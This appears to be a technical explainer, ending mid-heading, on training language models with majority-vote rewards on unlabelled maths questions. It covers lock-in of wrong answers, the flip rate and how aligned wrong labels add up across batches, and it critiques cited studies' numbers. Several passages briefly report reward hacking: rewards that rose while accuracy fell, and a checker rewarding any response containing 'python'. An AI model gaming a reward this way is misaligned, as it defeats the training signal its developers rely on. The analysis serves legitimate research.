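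The majority answer is still a reasonable guess. Larger majorities are usually more reliable, as Huang and colleagues found on GSM8K, so dropping questions with close votes can raise the average accuracy of the labels. But if one in ten questions with a 90% majority has the wrong label, we can't tell from the votes which ones those are.

### Lucky hits with more than two answers

Most maths questions have many possible answers, which changes the two-answer formula. The majority can be right even when ρ is below a half, so B now depends on whether the correct answer is the most probable one, and V depends mainly on how far the most probable answer leads the runner-up. When the most probable answer is wrong, an unusual draw is also less likely to make the correct answer win. If a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, another 35% and the correct one 20%, the second wrong answer will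 usually win when the first loses. For such questions U is therefore at least 1 − V, and often more.

With more than two answers, some rewards can be right even though the label is wrong. These are the "lucky hits" that Zuo and colleagues described. Only samples with some other wrong answer get the right reward, so when the majority is wrong:

share of rewards that are right = 1 − vote share of the majority answer − vote share of the correct answer

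A yes/no question has only two possible answers, so when the majority is wrong, every reward is wrong. For 91, the majority is wrong in 94.6% of votes with 63 samples.

In the table, the effect vanishes as a wrong majority grows. The row with nine wrong votes is the earlier example with answers A, B and C.

| Samples with the wrong majority answer | Samples with the correct answer | Samples with other wrong answers | Right rewards |
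|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 12 of 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 of 16 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 of 16 |
| 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 of 16 |

Training can move a question down this table, because each update favours the majority answer. The protection is therefore strongest at the start, when the wrong answers are scattered. If all sixteen samples end up giving the same wrong answer, each wrongly receives a reward of 1. The average reward is then also 1, so every advantage is 0 and the question no longer affects the model.

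Zuo and colleagues drew the odd conclusion that a weaker model may get more accurate rewards. This follows from the formula if the model's mistakes are scattered. On AIME 2024, the accuracy of their labels rarely exceeded 50% during training, yet the accuracy of the rewards stayed above 75%. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the same competition, and only 61.4% of its majority-vote rewards were correct.

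High overall accuracy can also hide what kind of errors remain. When Shen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on MATH-500 problems, reward accuracy was 94.7% in the first 15 updates and 94.2% in the last 15. In those last 15 updates, 82% of the errors were rewards of 1 for wrong answers. The lucky hits kept the average up but did not reduce the number of wrong answers that training reinforced.

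### Asking voters to predict the vote

The identification argument applies only to rules that use votes alone. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people to answer a question and also to predict how others would answer it. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people answered yes, presumably because it is a large, famous city in the state. The minority who answered no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Yes voters expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while no voters expected to be outnumbered. Yes therefore received fewer votes than predicted, and the rule selected no. For Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina, yes received more votes than predicted, so the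 rule selected yes.

Prelec and colleagues also built an idealised model in which the two questions get the same votes, cast with the same confidence. In the model, Philadelphia is not the capital and two in three people vote yes, but 20 in 21 would if it were. Columbia is the capital and two in three people vote yes, but only one in six would if it were not. Each voter knows these rates and how likely each answer was beforehand, but not which answer is true.

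| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer, which is correct | No | Yes |

Unlike weighting votes by confidence, using voters' predictions of each other's answers can separate these questions. For ideal voters in an unlimited crowd, Prelec and colleagues proved that the surprisingly popular answer, the one chosen more often than voters predicted, is the best one given the available evidence. Real voters are less reliable, but across 490 items on subjects from state capitals to skin lesions, the rule still made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted near-even splits, which gave the rule little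 information.

*Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) adapted the idea to groups of classifiers and reported better accuracy than majority voting. The results for language models are less encouraging. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) estimated the models' predictions from how often each pair of models' answers occurred together across many questions, instead of asking the models for them. In a simulation with two possible answers and four voters with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%. An inverted version, which computes the predictions as if each voter had given a different answer, was right 90.5% of the time.

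Ai and colleagues attribute this to language models having weaker shared biases than human crowds, which leaves the rule less to correct. The simulation cannot test that explanation because its voters make independent errors by design. A more relevant test used 13,886 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On each question, at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting got 17.2% of the questions right, the inverted rule got 18.7%, and weighting each model by its estimated accuracy got only 24.8%.

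A self-consistency reward has another problem, because all its votes come from one model. Ai and colleagues prove that majority voting is the best rule on average when all voters are equally accurate. Their surprisingly popular rule then gives the same result, because an answer's predicted votes rise more slowly than its actual votes, so the most frequent answer always wins. The basic proof assumes that votes are independent given the correct answer. Repeated samples from a model with a systematic error on a question break this assumption, although Ai and colleagues also extend their results to a more general setting that doesn't require it.

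A version closer to the original method would ask the model, after each sample, to predict how its other samples will answer the same question. Ai and colleagues did not test this. It could help if samples with the minority answer expected most others to disagree, as the people who knew about Harrisburg did. But people in a crowd know different things, while all the samples come from the same parameters, so the model's predictions may contain the same mistake as its answers.

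### Using the written solutions

Samples also contain reasoning, which the vote doesn't use. A solution that says 91 is not prime will often include the factors 7 and 13, and multiplying them confirms the answer. A solution that says 97 is not prime cannot contain a correct factorisation. The votes on the two questions are identical, but a rule that uses the reasoning can in principle tell them apart.

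Extracting that information can require correct answers. Shen and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether solutions from a model trained with the majority-vote reward were correct. Before any special training, the judge accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. After training on a separate set of questions with known answers, it accepted 18.4%, and its overall accuracy rose from 71.9% to 86.5%.

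## How many questions does majority-vote training make worse?

Average accuracy doesn't show how many questions majority-vote training makes worse, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time on 45 questions out of 100. On the other 55, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average single-sample accuracy is 43.5%. If training makes it always give its majority answer, its accuracy rises to 100% on the 45 questions and falls to zero on the 55. The average rises to 45%, even though more than half of the questions get worse.

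Counting the questions that majority-vote training makes worse requires tracking each question separately and checking the model's answers against an answer key that the training never uses. Lin, Kuai and colleagues did this in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained each model on the unlabelled questions of AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, taking each majority vote over 64 samples and updating the model on 32. Training made 60 passes through each 30-question AIME set and 30 passes each through AMC (83 questions) and MATH-500 (500 questions).

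### Six outcomes for a question

Lin and colleagues measured the share of a question's sampled answers that were correct. They averaged this over the first three checkpoints (saved states of the model during training) to get a starting accuracy, and over the last five to get a final accuracy. The two numbers determine the class:

| Class | Starting accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | at least 0.7 | at least 0.6 |
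| Degraded | at least 0.5 | more than 0.2 below the start |
| Learned | below 0.15 | at least 0.5 |
| Marginal degraded | from 0.15 to just under 0.7 | more than 0.15 below the start |
| Marginal stable | from 0.15 to just under 0.7 | at most 0.15 below the start, or higher |
| Always wrong | below 0.15 | below 0.5 |

When they pooled the three models' results on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, they found that 44.5% of questions were stable and right, 21.6% were degraded and 0.7% were learned, or 31 degraded questions for every learned one. The separate results vary widely. The table gives them as percentages, along with single-sample accuracy before and after training.

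| Model and benchmark | Degraded | Learned | Stable always right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 53.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 43.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AMC | 12.0 | 1.2 | 24.1 | 20.6 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 4.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 13.8 | 0.6 | 63.0 | 77.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 1.2 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 52.4 |
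| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 6.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 74.4 | 52.9 | 89.1 |

On AIME, 3.3% is a single question. MATH-500 dominates the pooled figures, with 1,500 of the 1,590 model-question pairs. Llama on MATH-500 accounts for 269 of the roughly 343 degraded pairs, so the headline figure of 21.6% mostly reflects one small model on one benchmark. Among all other pairs, about 7% are degraded.

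### Llama's accuracy on MATH-500

Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.2 points while 53.8% of its questions degraded. Lin and colleagues explain that the average hides the damage because the model became more consistent on questions it could already solve. The example with 100 questions shows that this can happen, but their own measurements rule it out as the explanation here. They report how much accuracy changed on average in each class, and multiplying these changes by the size of each class gives the effect on the whole benchmark:

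| Class | Share of questions | Mean change in accuracy | Effect on overall accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 53.8% | −0.63 | −33.9 |
| Marginal degraded | 6.4% | −0.31 | −2.0 |
| Marginal stable | 0.4% | −0.05 | 0.0 |
| Stable always right | 2.8% | −0.04 | −0.1 |
| Learned | 0.2% | +0.76 | +0.2 |
| Always wrong | 36.4% | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The total loss is about 36 points. Only 14 questions were stable and right, and their accuracy fell slightly, so they cannot have made up for the losses. Degraded questions fell by 0.63 on average, so their final accuracy averaged at most 0.37. Applying the same reasoning to every class gives a final accuracy of at most 31%, so it can't have been 52.1% either. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the maximum is 72%, but the reported accuracy is 81.0%.

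The reported accuracies may come from an earlier, better checkpoint than the last five. A run that improved and then collapsed would produce both sets of numbers. But Lin and colleagues describe Llama's accuracy as stable or slightly rising, which doesn't fit a collapse. They may instead have measured the two sets under different settings.

Another group's results also make the 53.8% hard to accept. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, the same Llama model went from 40.3% to 57.4% on MATH-500 at the final checkpoint with the ordinary majority-vote reward. In a run that appears to use the paper's own method, the trained Llama model solved about 90% of the questions that its majority vote had solved before training, along with some others. That method makes smaller updates on questions with close votes, so it may have lost fewer questions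 than ordinary training would. Even so, the model lost only about a tenth of the questions it had initially solved, which is far fewer than 53.8% of all questions.

### Sharpening or learning

Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the gains are sharpening, meaning that the model more consistently gives an answer it already favoured, and little is genuine learning. This is plausible, since the reward pushes the model towards its existing majority answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves, for an idealised version of the training, that the model converges on its initial majority answer. But the six classes are a poor test of Lin and colleagues' claim.

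The thresholds treat gains and losses differently. A question that falls from 70% to 45% counts as "degraded", but one that rises from 45% to 70% counts as "marginal stable". So does one that rises from 20% to 100%, as well as one that stays at 40%. To count as "learned", a question must start below 15% and end at 50% or more. The 31-to-1 ratio of degraded to learned questions therefore compares a broad class of losses with a narrow class of gains.

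The difference matters most for Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1%. Even if all its stable questions ended at 100%, they would supply only 74.4 of the final 89.1 points, and the learned and degraded questions could add at most 1.2. The other three classes must supply at least 13.5 points. If the always-wrong questions stayed near zero, as they did for the other two models, most of those points came from marginal stable questions that ended with high accuracy, some of which may have improved a lot.

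The classes also rely on a starting accuracy measured too late, over the first three checkpoints. On AIME 2024, Llama had four stable questions, each with a starting accuracy of at least 0.7. Those four alone would give an average accuracy of at least 9.3% over the 30 questions, but the untrained model scored 4.7%. Unless Lin and colleagues measured the two figures differently, the model had already improved by the first three checkpoints, and some questions they describe as solvable before training became solvable during it.

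Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 1.8% to 33.3%. The untrained model solved no question reliably, since solving even one of the 30 questions 70% of the time would have given it at least 2.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from questions on which it was usually wrong or gave no readable answer. Training may have taught the model to finish in time rather than given it new mathematical ability, because Qwen3 models tend to write long solutions and these runs cut solutions off at 3,072 tokens.

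A better test compares the trained model with the untrained model's majority vote, because a model that training only sharpens should end up close to that vote. Shafayat and colleagues did this after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test questions themselves. When both models took a majority vote over 32 samples, the trained model was only somewhat better. This supports the claim that most of the gain in single-sample accuracy comes from sharpening, and the test doesn't require sorting questions into classes.

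### The last correct votes

To see when correct answers disappear, Lin and colleagues also tracked the correct-vote rate for questions that ended up degraded or always wrong. This rate is the fraction of training steps at which the correct answer won the majority vote. For Llama on MATH-500, it started at about 58% and fell almost to zero by the last third of training. They call the early period in which the correct answer can still win the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window". It lasted for roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME sets.

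The 58% seems to reflect a mix of two very different groups of questions, rather than a close contest between a right and a wrong answer on the typical question. Llama had 269 degraded questions, which started with at least half of their samples correct, and 182 always-wrong ones, which started with fewer than 15% correct. If the correct answer won every early vote on the first group and none on the second, the rate would start at 269 out of 451, or 60%. The later fall also follows largely from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions, because they selected ones that ended badly, so the useful information is when the rate fell.

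This also makes the degraded questions puzzling. Lin and colleagues describe a correct minority that the majority gradually eliminates, but a degraded question starts with the correct answer in at least half of its samples. If the model trained on that question alone, the reward would normally push it towards the correct answer. A few unlucky early votes could reverse this for some questions that start near half, but the degraded questions started at 0.63 or higher on average. If so many of them really did get worse, updates from other questions probably caused it.

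### The flip rate as a warning

Nobody can measure the correct-vote rate when training on unlabelled questions, so Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate, which needs no answer key. For one question, it is the fraction of recent steps (the last five, in their experiments) at which the majority answer changed. If a model's majority answers to the question about primes below 20 are 9, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9 at six successive steps, the answer changed twice in five steps and the flip rate is 0.4. The average over all questions is the fraction of majority answers that change from one step to the next.

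In these runs, the flip rate rose early, peaked and then fell as the votes settled. Accuracy visibly dropped only after that. During Llama's high-flip period on MATH-500, 41.1% of samples contained the correct answer, compared with 3.3% after the flip rate collapsed. On AMC, the correct answer still won the vote on more than 31% of questions while the flip rate was rising.

A falling flip rate is not necessarily a bad sign, because the rate also falls when the votes settle on the correct answer. It does not identify questions where the model is confidently wrong from the start. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of its samples, the majority answer almost never changes, so the flip rate stays near zero throughout. The flip rate is therefore most useful for questions with close votes, where a few more steps could make the majority answer right or wrong.

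Flips come before changes in accuracy, and Lin and colleagues treat this order as causal evidence that controlling the flips improves accuracy. But the same order would also appear if one underlying change, such as growing confidence, caused both.

### Whether the damage is permanent

Lin and colleagues call the damage irreversible because questions that became degraded at any point in training "rarely" returned to being stable and correct. They observed this in runs of 30 or 60 passes, and "rarely" allows for exceptions.

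They also state that a wrong answer locks in once its vote share exceeds one half, which is too strong as a general rule. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 55% of the time and the correct one 45%. In a vote of 64 samples, the correct answer still wins outright about 18% of the time, and each win pushes the model back towards it. The wrong answer is likely to take over, but a share above one half doesn't guarantee that it will.

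An answer is more likely to be permanent once nearly all samples agree, since a unanimous vote produces no update. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied multiple-choice questions with single-token answers and counted a question as locked in when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 locked-in questions later switched to another answer.

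In principle, updates from other questions can still change the model's answer to a locked-in question. Such updates can correct wrong majorities that training hasn't reinforced. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that 13 of 66 wrong majorities on difficult MATH-500 questions outside the training set became correct within 20 steps. But the results for the 1,792 questions suggest that these updates rarely change an answer that has already locked in.

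### Agreement without accuracy, and with it

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports an extreme case of lock-in, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on AIME 2025. The model started with an accuracy of 0.8%, or about 8 correct answers in 960 samples. During training, its vote shares rose towards 100%, almost always for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell to zero. All four training methods that the paper compared, including its own, collapsed with this model on this benchmark.

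The model lost less than one point of accuracy because its accuracy was already close to zero. But its wrong answers became unanimous. Before training, a user could have told from a low vote share that an answer was unreliable, and after training that signal was gone. The six classes don't capture this kind of damage. If a question's most common wrong answer goes from 3 samples in 16 to all 16, the question is always wrong both before and after training, so its accuracy doesn't change.

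Lin and colleagues suggest that majority voting rarely produces a false consensus when a benchmark is far beyond a model's ability, citing Llama on AIME 2025. Its accuracy was 0.0% before and after training, and its answers to almost all the questions were always wrong. In the other paper, the same model started at 0.3% on the same benchmark and collapsed under the ordinary majority-vote reward. An unchanged accuracy near zero doesn't show whether the model's wrong answers have converged.

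Shafayat and colleagues saw equally strong agreement in their test-time run on AIME 2024, but without the loss of accuracy. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had settled on a single answer to nearly every question, and the majority-vote reward was close to its maximum. Accuracy rose quickly and then held steady. The model trained on the DAPO problems, by contrast, ended up giving the same answer to every problem.

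Final accuracies in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* show a similar pattern. With the ordinary majority-vote reward on AIME 2024, four of its five models ended at 3.3%, 13.3%, 16.7% and 20.0%. These are exactly 1, 4, 5 and 6 questions out of 30, as one would expect if all the samples for each question agreed. All four models had started lower, between 2.9% and 12.2%. Lock-in raised their average accuracy but probably removed any chance they had of solving the other 24 to 29 questions.

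Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that their AIME run stayed stable because it used only 30 questions. The model quickly settles on an answer to each, and the reward then no longer pushes it to change. A large training set keeps supplying questions on which the samples still disagree, so the pressure continues, and giving the same answer to every question eventually becomes the easiest way to make the samples agree. They did not test this by varying the number of questions. A small set also gives the model less to learn from, and in their test-time runs the improvement over the untrained model's majority vote was larger on the larger benchmarks.

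## When do wrong labels cancel across questions, and when do they add up?

Two accounts of majority-vote training differ on the effect of a wrong majority. In the question-level account, training pushes the model's answer to each question towards the one it already gives most often, so a wrong majority becomes permanent. In the batch-level account, each update combines many questions, and a wrong label does lasting harm only if many other wrong labels push the model in the same direction. Experiments support both accounts, but the experiments differ in how often the model is trained on the same question.

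### One question on its own

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* works out what the majority-vote reward does to a question that nothing else affects. In the calculation, the model gains by collecting reward and pays a penalty for moving away from its previous probabilities. The best trade-off multiplies the probability of every solution ending in the majority answer by the same factor k, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If q is the probability of the majority answer, then

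new q = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

In the earlier example, the wrong answer B had nine votes, the correct answer A had five and C had two. Suppose the model's probabilities match those votes and k is 2. Over three rounds, B rises from 56% to 72%, 84% and 91%, while A falls from 31% to 20%, 12% and 6%. A stays two and a half times as probable as C.

Real training takes only one small step per vote. The proof that B ends up with all the probability also assumes that B wins every vote and that every update makes B more probable. Updates from other questions could make either assumption false.

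To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 questions for 100 passes. The reward was the model's average log-probability for its own solution instead of a vote, but like a vote, it favours what the model already prefers. On 22 of the 25 questions, training only raised the model's confidence in its original greedy answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the two that improved, the highest-reward sample was usually right during training, so the model's confidence favoured the correct answer even though greedy decoding had missed it.

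A further test gave a result that the question-level account cannot explain. The researchers chose six other questions on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each one alone. The two questions that had improved earlier again changed from wrong to right, even though the model had trained only on a different question and mostly on wrong answers to it. These two were favourable test questions, because the model's confidence already leaned towards the correct answers.

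### Adding up a batch

For each question, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which to move the parameters. It adds the gradients of all the questions in the batch and applies the sum to parameters that every question shares. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, a small step along a question's own gradient changed Qwen3-1.7B-Base's output on that question less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. With 64 questions in the batch, the question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, for each of the three models tested.

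A wrong label therefore has little influence on its own question in any one update. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, a larger model in the same family, included 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong. The majority-vote update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them, according to an estimate that holds for small steps. Nearly all of that push came from the other questions.

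To find out when the other questions win, the researchers split the majority-vote update into two parts:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × gold update + E

Here the gold update is the one that the gold reward would give on the same samples, and E is perpendicular to it. The shrinkage β is the fraction by which movement in the gold direction is reduced. If β is 0.4, the model moves only 60% as far in that direction, much as it would with a lower learning rate. The misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of the gold update, and it measures how far the model moves in directions that the gold reward would not have moved it.

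The two rewards are identical wherever the majority answer is correct, so E is a sum of error vectors, one from each question with a wrong majority. The length of such a sum depends on how far the vectors point the same way. For B vectors with typical length s,

(length of the sum)² = B × s² × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ)

For vectors of equal length, the alignment ρ is the average cosine of the angle between pairs of different vectors. It is 0 if they point in unrelated directions and 1 if they are identical. The formula comes from multiplying out the square. Each of the B vectors paired with itself contributes s², and each of the B × (B − 1) pairs of different vectors contributes ρs² on average. The sum of 100 identical vectors is 100 times as long as one vector, while the sum of 100 unrelated vectors is 10 times as long. An alignment of just 0.02 raises that multiple from 10 to about 17.

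Now let ε be the share of questions with a wrong majority. Applying the formula to the εB error vectors and to the B gold gradients, then dividing, gives the misdirection:

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1) × ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1) × ρ_g)

The letters e and g mark the length and alignment of the error vectors and of the gold gradients.

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong in a batch of 256 questions, error vectors and gold gradients have the same typical length, and the gold alignment is 0.02. The denominator of R² is 1 + 255 × 0.02 = 6.1. If the errors are unaligned, R² is 0.3 / 6.1, or 0.049, and R is 0.22. If the errors also have an alignment of 0.02, R² is about 2.5 times as large and R is 0.35. The table gives R for other batch sizes.

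| Questions in the batch | Unaligned errors | Errors aligned at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Limit for ever larger batches | 0 | 0.30 |

With 16 questions, alignment hardly matters because there are too few errors to add up. A large enough batch removes the misdirection from unaligned errors, even though 30% of the labels are still wrong, but the misdirection from aligned errors never falls below 0.30. At 256 questions, the misdirection is 0.22 for unaligned errors and 0.35 for aligned ones, which turns the update about 12 and 19 degrees away from the gold direction if there is no shrinkage. Either angle may seem small for one update, but errors that keep pointing the same way also add up across updates.

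### Are real wrong majorities aligned?

The researchers measured gradients on five models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They stored a compressed gradient for every sampled solution, which let them compute the update that any reward would have produced on the same samples.

Directly comparing a majority-vote update with a gold update would understate their similarity, because even two gold updates from different questions point in somewhat different directions. Their cosine ranged from 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. So the researchers split the questions into halves and measured three cosines across the halves: X between majority vote and gold, Y between gold and gold, and Z between majority vote and majority vote. The ratio X / √(Y × Z) estimates the cosine between the average majority-vote and gold updates, with the noise from the choice of questions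 removed. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.

The estimated cosine was between 0.99 and 1.02 on all five models, so the average majority-vote update pointed the same way as the average gold update. A true cosine cannot exceed 1, but an estimate can because of sampling error. The 95% interval starts at 0.988 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but at 0.921 for Llama-3.2-3B, which would allow an angle of about 23 degrees.

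The alignments fit this result. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average pairwise cosine between gold gradients was 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.007 on questions with a wrong one. Between error vectors, it was 0.0004 and 0.0002, respectively, about the same as for a purely random reward. The wrong majorities in these maths problems seem mostly unrelated to one another.

These comparisons leave out questions where the samples are all right or all wrong, because the gold reward gives no update on them. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 questions. The majority-vote reward often still produces an update on such questions, as in the earlier example where all sixteen samples were wrong and three agreed on D. When the researchers put these questions back, the estimated cosine between the average updates was still 0.985. But misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43, about twice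 the figure in the worked example, to 0.75. A much larger batch would average out this extra error, but with 256 questions per step it affects every update.

### Random flips and a shared rule

Another experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base separated the number of errors from their alignment. Some of the gold rewards were flipped from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, either at random or by one rule for every question, which flipped the rewards of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the estimated cosine with the average gold update.

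| Rewards flipped | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips shrink the update without changing its direction. With 20% of labels flipped, a correct solution gets an average reward of 0.8 and an incorrect one 0.2. The gap between them falls from 1 to 0.6, so after subtracting the baseline, every average advantage is 60% of its gold value. The length rule in effect gives short solutions a bonus on every question. At 20%, it turned the update about 73 degrees away from the gold direction, and at 30% the update pointed slightly against that direction.

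Random flips do less harm than wrong majorities because each flip changes the reward of only one solution, whereas a wrong majority changes the rewards of many solutions to the same question together. The experiment shows that the alignment of errors can matter far more than the error rate. The evidence that wrong majorities are unaligned comes from the direct measurements.

Studies of faulty answer checkers support the same conclusion. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates errors that occur regardless of the response from errors tied to some feature of it, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger the second kind by producing the feature, but it cannot learn to trigger random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested both in training. Moderate random noise slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker accepted answers that were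 only approximately right, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and training stalled below the level it reached with a clean reward. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", true reward collapsed to almost zero. These checkers did not use majority votes, so the results support the general principle but not the claim that wrong majorities behave like random noise.

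The principle suggests that majority-vote training should do worst on misconceptions that affect many questions. Suppose the belief that 1 is a prime number makes the labels wrong on 3% of the questions, and the resulting errors have an alignment of 0.5. In a batch of 1,024, with the other numbers as before, these 31 or so questions give a misdirection of about 0.15, which is more than the 0.12 from 307 unrelated wrong labels. The alignment of 0.5 is a guess, and nobody in these studies measured it for a real misconception. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts that verified answers should help most where misconceptions are common, but the researchers did not test this. Their shared rule concerned the length of solutions, not a false belief about the subject.

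### Repairs on questions outside the training set

If other questions influence the update, majority-vote training should sometimes correct a wrong majority on a question that the model never trains on. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems drawn from a set of 29,000, using 256 questions per step and 16 samples per question, and tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 questions. They took each majority from 64 samples. Within 20 steps, training corrected 13 of 66 wrong majorities (19.7%), which are the 13 repairs reported earlier.

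Some wrong majorities would become correct by chance if the model answered again. To estimate how many, the researchers compared two separate sets of 32 samples from the trained model. Four of the 55 wrong majorities (7.3%) in one set were correct in the other. The repair rate was nearly three times this, although a baseline of four questions is uncertain. In the other direction, 3 of the 68 correct majorities became wrong.

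Training with the majority-vote reward repaired some wrong majorities, but the gold reward improved majority-vote accuracy almost four times as much. On all 500 MATH-500 questions, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps with the majority-vote reward, and to 84.5% with the gold reward. Single-sample accuracy rose by about 24 points with the majority-vote reward and 26 with the gold reward. So most of the gain from majority-vote training was sharpening, consistent with the question-level account.

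It is unclear why the runs diverge if their average updates agree. If noise in each update is to blame, a larger batch should narrow the gap. With the batch doubled to 512 questions, the gold-label run was still ahead on the hard questions at step 10, by 58.2% to 54.5%, though the interval for the difference just included zero.

Small errors may also add up if they persist from step to step. The researchers compared the total error vectors from steps 3 to 11 of the majority-vote run and found an average cosine of 0.030 between different steps, against 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold gradients. The sum of the errors also grew slightly faster than expected by chance. Doubling the number of steps multiplied its size by about 1.51, compared with 1.45 when the researchers randomly flipped the sign of each step's error and 1.70 for gold gradients.

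An alignment of ρ = 0.03 is small, but when vectors are added, their shared part overtakes the unrelated part after roughly 1/ρ terms, which here means about 33 steps. The run lasted only 26 steps, and the researchers did not analyse its last stretch, in which the model's output became much more random. They measured gradients in five models but trained only this one, so there is much less evidence about what happens over a whole run. They also note that Qwen models can improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness.

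### Fresh questions and repeated ones

How often each question repeats helps reconcile the two accounts. The majority-vote run above used about 5,000 questions in 20 steps, less than a fifth of its training set. Each wrong label could influence the model only about once, in an update shared with 255 other questions. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, recorded their losses on small test sets that the model went through 30 or 60 times.

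Wrong labels can add up when training repeats the same questions. If a question keeps the same wrong majority, its errors point in much the same direction on every pass, so 60 passes can add up to nearly 60 times one error, while 60 unrelated errors would add up to only about 8 times one. Small question sets also tend to mean small batches, where a question's own gradient has more influence. In a batch of eight questions, it accounted for 3% of the change in the model's output on Qwen3-4B-Base, 10% on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 30% on Llama-3.2-3B. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* names repeated questions as a case where errors should accumulate, but its runs did not include such a case.

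Hwang and colleagues give more direct evidence that small repeated sets follow the question-level account. Before training, they predicted which answer each multiple-choice question would lock into, using only the model's starting probabilities and a measurement of how an update to one answer moves the others. Their method had no constants fitted to the outcomes, yet it beat a statistical model that did, even when up to 64 questions shared the parameters. They attribute the outcome to a short period of competition near the start of training, when a few chance votes can decide between two close answers.

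A model can lock in wrong answers on its training questions without getting worse on others. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on only 32 problems from DAPO, all chosen because the majority answer was wrong with a vote share above 40%. After about 100 steps, the majority answer was never correct on any of them, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. The wrong answers don't seem to have hurt performance on other questions, and something useful carried over. It is unclear what that was, and it may have had little to do with the labels, since Qwen models readily improve under unrelated rewards.

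From this, one might conclude that many fresh questions are always safer. The same researchers found the opposite over longer runs. They trained the model on random subsets of DAPO with a batch of 32 questions and stopped every run after 600 steps:

| Questions in the training set | Times each question came up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
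| 16,384 | about 1 | Reward rose while accuracy fell |

Training on sets of 2,048 and 8,192 questions also failed. Three repeats with different random seeds confirmed the contrast between 32 and 512 questions, which fits Shafayat and colleagues' conjecture about their 30-question set. After 600 steps, the model's output had drifted about twice as far from the original model's with 512 questions as with 32. With fresh questions, errors stayed unaligned over 20 steps, but the failures in the table developed over a longer run.

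### How many questions can collapse together

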